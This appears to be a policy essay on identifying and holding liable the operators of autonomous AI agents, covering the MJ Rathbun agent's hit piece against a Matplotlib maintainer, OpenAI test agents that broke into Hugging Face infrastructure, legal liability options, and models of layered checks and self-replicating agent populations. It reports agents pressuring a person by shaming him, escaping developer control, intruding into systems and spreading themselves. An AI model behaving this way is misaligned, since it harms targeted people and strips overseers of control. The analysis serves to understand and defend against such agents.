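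When the operator self-hosts the model, no outside provider logs the requests. Such a log is often the best evidence of what the operator wanted, and the company holding it has no reason to falsify it. A self-hosted agent may keep a similar log, but the operator can alter or erase it. Other records can survive, including the cloud company's customer record if the operator rents the machine, and any credential that a website checked before the agent acted.

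### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh interpreted the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

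Identifying the agent was fairly easy. MJ Rathbun worked through its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified itself as running on OpenClaw, a free harness. GitHub's public activity data showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that pace, so the data strongly suggest that software was doing the work. They don't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

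Nobody knew who the operator was. Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. He proposed that the operator prove control of the agent anonymously by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and had mostly sent the agent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they apologised but did not explain why they had left the agent running for those six days.

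The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The use of hosted models therefore did not reveal the operator's identity to the victim, Shambaugh. Each provider may have had an account name and part of the log, but Shambaugh would have had to find out which companies they were and then persuade a court to order them to disclose this information.

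The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The agent had posted nearly the same text, but this is weak confirmation because the operator controlled the agent's accounts and could have written both versions. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. He had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, so he could not refine these estimates much further.

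Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The post had done some damage by then. According to The Decoder, roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Shambaugh has since called for rules that would identify agents, link them to their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce all this.

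### Five days without a suspect

Hugging Face had much better records than Shambaugh but still could not name the operator of the agents that attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model they used, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

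Hugging Face could not use hosted models for the reconstruction because the providers' safety filters blocked requests to analyse the log. The log contained real attack commands, and the filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. That access could avoid this problem if defenders are vetted before an incident.

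*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified the attackers partly by chance. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, it was investigating misbehaviour by agents it had been testing. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible.

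OpenAI said in its statement that its own security team discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Willison's timeline, which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, fits part of each account. According to the timeline, OpenAI found some of the misbehaviour itself but did not connect it to the break-in until the two companies compared what they knew.

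The public learned who operated the agent five days after the disclosure and about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This was a favourable case because the operator was a large American company that kept records, investigated itself and contacted the victim. A criminal running an open-weight model would do none of this. Hugging Face could still have reconstructed the events and given the network addresses to the police, but the police would have had to work through the companies behind those addresses one at a time.

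### How the suspect changes the response

In a national emergency, a government's response may depend on who it thinks is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with 50 participants in total. About a third were current or former officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. They played members of the US National Security Council responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

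Participants preferred a different response for each possible attacker, and these responses were incompatible because a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If the attacker was a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

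Participants therefore wanted a quick way to find an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also identified measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

The exercise is evidence of how such people reason under pressure, but not of which response would work. Its designers chose to withhold the attacker's identity, but the Hugging Face case suggests that this uncertainty is realistic. If those agents had disabled a power grid, there would have been several days in which officials might have blamed the wrong country for a test run by an American company.

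### Whom the law could hold liable

OpenAI's admission settled who had operated the agents, and the dispute moved to liability. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI's foundation and its main company, alleging that they had created a public nuisance and misled people about safety. The suit also names a hundred placeholder defendants so the state can add others it identifies later.

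Even when the operator is known, it controls much of the evidence. In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed report while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI published a fuller account in August. The California Attorney General complains that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Still, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

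California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both organisations, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalties. Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

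OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so the case is unlikely to decide whether a developer is responsible for what a stranger does with published weights. Several other rules could apply to developers of open-weight models.

The simplest approach is to hold the operator liable. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, considers this principle important but incomplete. It does not settle how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without anyone's authorisation, and even perfect logs are of little use if nothing connects an agent to the party responsible for it.

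AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI agent's autonomy for the harm, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. In a California lawsuit against MJ Rathbun's operator, Shambaugh would probably still have to prove carelessness, for instance by pointing to the instruction for the agent to answer people without asking first.

Blycha and colleagues cite a warning from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that the law often bases a person's liability for an agent on how much control they exercise, so an operator might reduce their liability by supervising less. The rule proposed in *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would remove this incentive by making whoever runs a model responsible for its actions, including a private person who runs an open-weight model at home. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein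 in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to avoid strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for AI makers if judges consider AI socially useful. A no-fault rule for operators might therefore need new legislation.

Duties could also be placed on those who supply an agent's tools, such as its harness, its rented machine or the platform where it posts. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors failed to warn customers about foreseeable risks. A warning would do little to stop someone who intends harm. A duty to act on complaints would be more useful, since a platform could suspend an agent's account until its operator replied. But as the payment cases showed, companies that fear penalties may also drop lawful customers.

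Developer liability would apply even earlier. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on Just Security on 2 December, also finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. In Europe, a revised product liability directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity and does not cover damage to reputation.

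The think tank interface suggests Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a legal model. The Act moves liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. That arrangement fits a hosted agent better than a self-hosted one, because the developer of an open-weight model has no control over downloaded copies. An article in Lawfare argues that the better users can understand an agent's risks, the more responsibility they should bear, partly so that developers can still release useful but imperfect tools. Under that approach, a person who deliberately removed a model's safeguards would have a weak case for blaming its developer.

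Registration would identify a responsible person before anything goes wrong, as it does for cars and ships. Blycha and colleagues describe a three-tier plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier records its responsible deployer, function and permissions, and offers some legal protection in return. The full tier adds a procedure for settling disputes and a surety bond, which is money that a victim can claim if the operator doesn't pay. Blycha and colleagues want agents registered at the moment of creation, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

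Insurance would spread the cost of accidents. Insurers could reward careful operators by charging less for agents with tight spending limits and reliable logs. But insurers normally refuse to cover harm that a customer intended, so ordinary insurance is of little use against fraudsters.

### Four hard cases

These rules work best when the operator is known, solvent, nearby and still in control of the agent. The table shows how they work when one of these conditions isn't met.

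| | Anonymous | Insolvent | Foreign | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator liability** | Nobody to sue until someone finds a name | The victim wins but collects little | Depends on a foreign court, or on property within reach | An estate may pay for past harm, but nobody can stop the agent |
| **Duties on suppliers** | The victim can sue a supplier that broke its duty | The supplier may be able to pay | Works best if the supplier is in the victim's country | A host can switch off the machine when nobody answers |
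| **Developer liability** | Requires identifying the model and usually proving a fault or defect | A large developer can pay | The developer may be foreign too | May compensate the victim, but can't stop a self-hosted agent |
| **Registration** | Few such operators will register unless services demand it | Supplies a name, but no money without a bond | Needs a local representative or cooperation between countries | A missed renewal can reveal the absence |
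| **Insurance** | Needs a fund for victims of unknown operators | Pays up to the policy's limit | Works if the policy covers harm abroad | Pays only for harm the policy covers before it lapses |

Most of these rules fail at the outset if the operator is anonymous. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements to liability law, not an overhaul. That is plausible for disputes between known parties, but refining the law doesn't bring an unknown operator to court. A fund could still compensate victims. In Britain, a body funded by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers. If operators paid $2 a year for each of 10 million registered agents, a similar fund could cover 500 losses a year of $40,000 each. However, lawful operators would be paying for harm caused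 by untraced ones, and the fund would do nothing to prevent that harm.

Finding an insolvent operator may not help the victim much either. If an agent causes $400,000 of damage and its operator has $20,000, the victim can recover 5 percent. A $50,000 bond would raise that to 17.5 percent. The operator also has little financial reason to prevent a $4 million loss more carefully than a $20,000 one, since either would take everything they own. A large bond would encourage more care but exclude a student with a harmless research agent, so the amount would have to depend on what the agent can do.

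To hold a foreign operator accountable, a court needs something within its reach, such as a bank account or a local company. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services based elsewhere to appoint a legal representative in the EU, whom regulators can hold liable. A registry could require the same of foreign operators, though only those who wanted access to the local market would comply. Someone running a fraud from a country that doesn't cooperate would ignore the requirement, and the victim would be left with claims against local suppliers that had broken their own duties.

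An agent's operator may be a person who has died or a company that has dissolved. AB 316 limits the defenses a defendant can raise, so it doesn't help when there is no defendant. An agent's registration could list a successor who must take over the agent or shut it down. If nobody responds, requiring the hosting company to suspend the machine would end the harm faster than a lawsuit could, except where copies of the agent are running on stolen machines.

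## How much partial enforcement is enough

Hosting companies, banks, platforms and courts will all miss some harmful agents, and nobody can recall the weights those agents run on. Downstream enforcement can make up for that only if the misses are rare enough for the kind of harm in question. Nobody has measured what share of harmful attempts each kind of company stops, so the calculations here use invented figures to illustrate how the answer changes.

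### Four checks and one false passport

Suppose an operator needs a platform account, a rented machine, a payment account and an agent credential, and each provider turns away 70 percent of harmful attempts. If the providers make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81 percent, which is 8,100 of every million attempts.

Multiplying the miss rates in this way is the usual argument for layered defences, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the result needs correcting wherever the layers don't fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) show how large the correction can be in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same conditions, they would all fail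 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

The four providers could have the same problem. If one false identity fools all of them, anyone who gets past the first gets past the rest, and 30 percent of attempts succeed, or 300,000 of a million. Now suppose the overlap is only partial. Each provider still stops 70 percent of attempts overall, but 10 percent of attempts use an identity that fools all four. If the providers judge the remaining attempts independently, about 10.2 percent of all attempts get past all four, more than twelve times as many as when every attempt is judged independently.

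Some overlap between checks is likely, because banks, cloud companies and registries would tend to ask for the same passports and driving licences. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned that generative AI had made false identity documents cheaper to produce, and that criminals had used them to open bank accounts and laundered money through those accounts. Stolen identities can also work repeatedly. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how North Korean workers and their American helpers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies between 2021 and 2024. The helpers also set up shell companies with financial accounts, which made the workers look legitimate to employers, so passing one check helped them pass another.

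Companies that use AI to examine documents may share blind spots even if they buy from different suppliers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

A check that doesn't depend on identity adds more protection than checking the same documents again. If the payment company replaced its document check with a delay on large transfers, and the delay stopped 70 percent of attempts regardless of who made them, the share getting through would fall from 30 to 9 percent. Shared documents also help defenders in one way. FinCEN notes that banks often find forgeries when they re-examine the documents a customer used to open an account, and a bank that told the other providers could get all of that customer's accounts closed at once.

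### The return on an attempt

Suppose each success earns the operator $50. At a pass rate of 0.81 percent, an attempt returns about $0.41 on average, so enforcement deters profit-seeking operators only if each attempt costs them more than $0.41. If one false identity defeats all four checks, the average return rises to $15, and many more operators will find an attempt worthwhile.

A person could rarely make an attempt for $0.41, but an agent might. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of hacking exercises that different models could solve reliably. The closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If an attempt to get past the four checks cost as much as one exercise, a million attempts would lose about $12 million with the closed model and make a profit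 of $125,000 with the open-weight model. Opening accounts is a different task from hacking, so these prices show only how far costs can fall.

A fifth independent check would cut the average return to $0.12 and make the cheaper model unprofitable too, until its price fell by more than half. Defenders would do better to impose a cost that doesn't depend on the price of computing. If every failed attempt used up a $5 account, for example, the operator would lose money even if running the agent cost nothing. But an operator who could use the same account for a hundred attempts would pay only $0.05 per attempt, so providers would have to close suspicious accounts quickly.

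### Frequent losses and single disasters

A government could mean at least three things by "enough". It might want to reduce the total harm from frequent small incidents, prevent any single catastrophic act, or keep the number of self-sustaining agents from growing.

Imperfect checks work best against frequent, small harms. Suppose a million attempted frauds would cost victims $50 each, or $50 million in total. Four independent checks that each stop 70 percent of attempts would reduce the loss to $405,000. If the checks all shared one weakness, they would still reduce it by 70 percent. Spam filters have succeeded by this standard, even though millions of unwanted messages still get through. The main risk is that cheap agents increase the number of attempts. If operators made 100 million attempts, victims would lose $40.5 million even with the four independent checks, nearly as much as they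 would lose from one million attempts with no checks.

For a catastrophic act, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters most. If 0.81 percent of attempts get through, the chance of at least one success is 8 percent over ten independent attempts and 56 percent over a hundred. Keeping it below 1 percent over a hundred attempts would mean letting through only about one in 10,000, which would take eight independent checks that each stop 70 percent of the attempts reaching them. Few activities pass through eight services that fail for unrelated reasons. It may be easier to reduce the number of people who try, through the threat of arrest or by keeping the most dangerous models private, than to add that many checks.

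The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several layers of defence for general-purpose AI, including controls on both the model and the wider ecosystem. It also warns that these layers are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they are designed mainly to prevent accidents. An attacker can look for a combination of weaknesses that an accident would hit only by chance.

### Agents that replace themselves

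Self-sustaining agents grow in number if they start new agents faster than people remove the old ones. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a model of this adapted from the study of animal populations. In each period, every agent tries to start others. If *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* the average number of agents that a success adds, and *μ* the share of existing agents lost in the period, the population grows when *κq* is greater than *μ*, so the break-even success rate is *μ*/*κ*.

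Suppose 1,000 agents each make one attempt a week, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success adds one agent. If companies remove 8 percent of the agents each week, the population grows to about 2,800 in a year. If they remove 12 percent, it shrinks to about 350.

Faster agents are much harder to contain. Suppose a copy survived for 10 days on average, about as long as companies typically take to detect an intrusion, and made one attempt an hour. It would make 240 attempts in its lifetime and need one success to replace itself, a break-even rate of about 0.42 percent. A pass rate of 0.81 percent, low enough to prevent 99 percent of small frauds, would let this population double in about a week. If companies halved the average survival time to five days, the population would slowly shrink at the same pass rate.

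Real success rates could be higher or lower. The open-weight agents that Air and colleagues tested succeeded far more often than this, but their targets were deliberately weak. The calculation also assumes that the agents never run out of vulnerable machines.

Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that a population of cooperating agents can shrink while it is small but grow once it passes a certain size, if larger groups are better at breaking into computers. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to maintain its size, so a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline. Even if collaboration helped only slightly, a group of more than about 463 would grow.

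Under the same assumptions, doubling the rate at which defenders remove agents would raise that threshold from 463 to about 1.7 million. Early removal could therefore be very valuable, but such a sensitive result is also a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory, and it doesn't show that any existing agents are near such a threshold. They also assume that defenders find the same share of agents whatever the group's size, although a large group might be easier to notice.

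### Where blocked activity goes

Blocking harmful agents does less good when some of them move to another provider. If a cloud company blocks 700 of 1,000 harmful agents and 280 of those then run on another company's machines, the number of harmful agents falls by 42 percent instead of 70 percent.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is usually limited. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder or riskier in particular settings. Displacement was the exception, and when it occurred it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. Crime sometimes also fell in places the measures didn't cover. One explanation is that burglars who find a street better protected have to look for another one, learn its risks and accept a possibly smaller reward, and many don't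 bother.

These findings may not apply to agents, because moving a program to another server takes little effort. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) describes relocation as effectively "free" for cybercriminals compared with offline criminals. Attacks sold by booters, for instance, returned to their previous level about six weeks after police seized the sites.

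Some technical crimes have nevertheless almost disappeared without moving elsewhere. In the 1990s, American criminals copied the identifying numbers that mobile phones broadcast and programmed them into other phones to make free calls. By 1995, this fraud and a related one cost phone companies about $800 million a year. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, found that the industry's technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated both by the end of the decade, with little sign of displacement to other kinds of phone fraud. The thieves wanted access to the phone companies' own networks, so they couldn't switch to a less careful supplier.

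European payment companies have had a more mixed result. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported that the requirement had helped to reduce fraud, especially on cards (ECB 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Criminals may have shifted to those payments to avoid the checks, or the payments may always have been riskier. Clearer signs of adaptation are that criminals increasingly trick customers into approving payments themselves, and that total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

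Blocked users may also wait. In 2022, internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, and its users quickly moved to the messaging service Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that they returned once the forum was back online, and that few moved to its main competitor. Their attachment to the forum limited how many settled elsewhere, but it also helped the forum survive.

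Tighter checks can change who commits a crime as well as where. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security research centre CREST, describes how cocaine traffickers began using port employees to bypass checks or supply access cards after Rotterdam's port improved its security. An operator who could no longer deceive a hosting company might similarly try to bribe its staff.

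Displacement should be lowest for activities that must use a particular regulated service, such as taking money from a victim's bank account, and highest for those that can use any of many interchangeable hosts.

### Better models for attackers and defenders

The harm from each miss will probably increase as open-weight models improve. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The estimates use different tests, but all put the gap at under a year.

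If the average harm from a successful attempt doubled every year, providers would have to halve the pass rate every year to keep total harm steady. They would need to add another independent check about every 21 months, each stopping 70 percent of attempts, and they would soon run out of checks that are really independent.

Defenders can use the same models, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare. Commentators disagree about how much this helps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

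A recent experiment supports Papadatos's point that finding a flaw first is not enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw before people can install the fix.

### Evidence against each position

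Supporters of the three positions have not agreed on a test that would settle their dispute, but each position implies predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Denton's case for downstream enforcement depends on companies obstructing agents enough to reduce harm. The case would be weaker if undercover tests showed that one false identity usually gets past cloud, payment and platform checks together, or if harm fell no more in countries that introduced strict checks than in similar countries without them. Denton's argument allows for some agents moving elsewhere, but if nearly all the blocked agents soon resumed work that way, supporters would have to give up the claim that intermediaries can compensate for uncontrolled weights.

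The case for controlling weights and chips would be weaker if models its supporters considered catastrophically dangerous had been public for years and companies still removed harmful agents faster than they spread. It would also be weaker if governments restricted releases and equally capable models appeared anyway, from countries outside the agreement or from training runs too small to detect. The first kind of evidence is hard to obtain safely because someone has to release such a model, and Barnett could reasonably answer that a government shouldn't run that experiment.

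Supporters of hardening expect defenders to keep up if they get enough money and help. They would have to reconsider if well-funded hospitals and schools suffered more damage with each new generation of open-weight models, or if attacks regularly arrived before fixes did. Researchers would have to compare protected and unprotected hospitals over the same period, because cheaper agents could increase attacks on both. Supporters of open access separately predict that identity checks will shut out many lawful users. Audits could contradict this by finding that providers rarely refused such users and restored service within days when they did.
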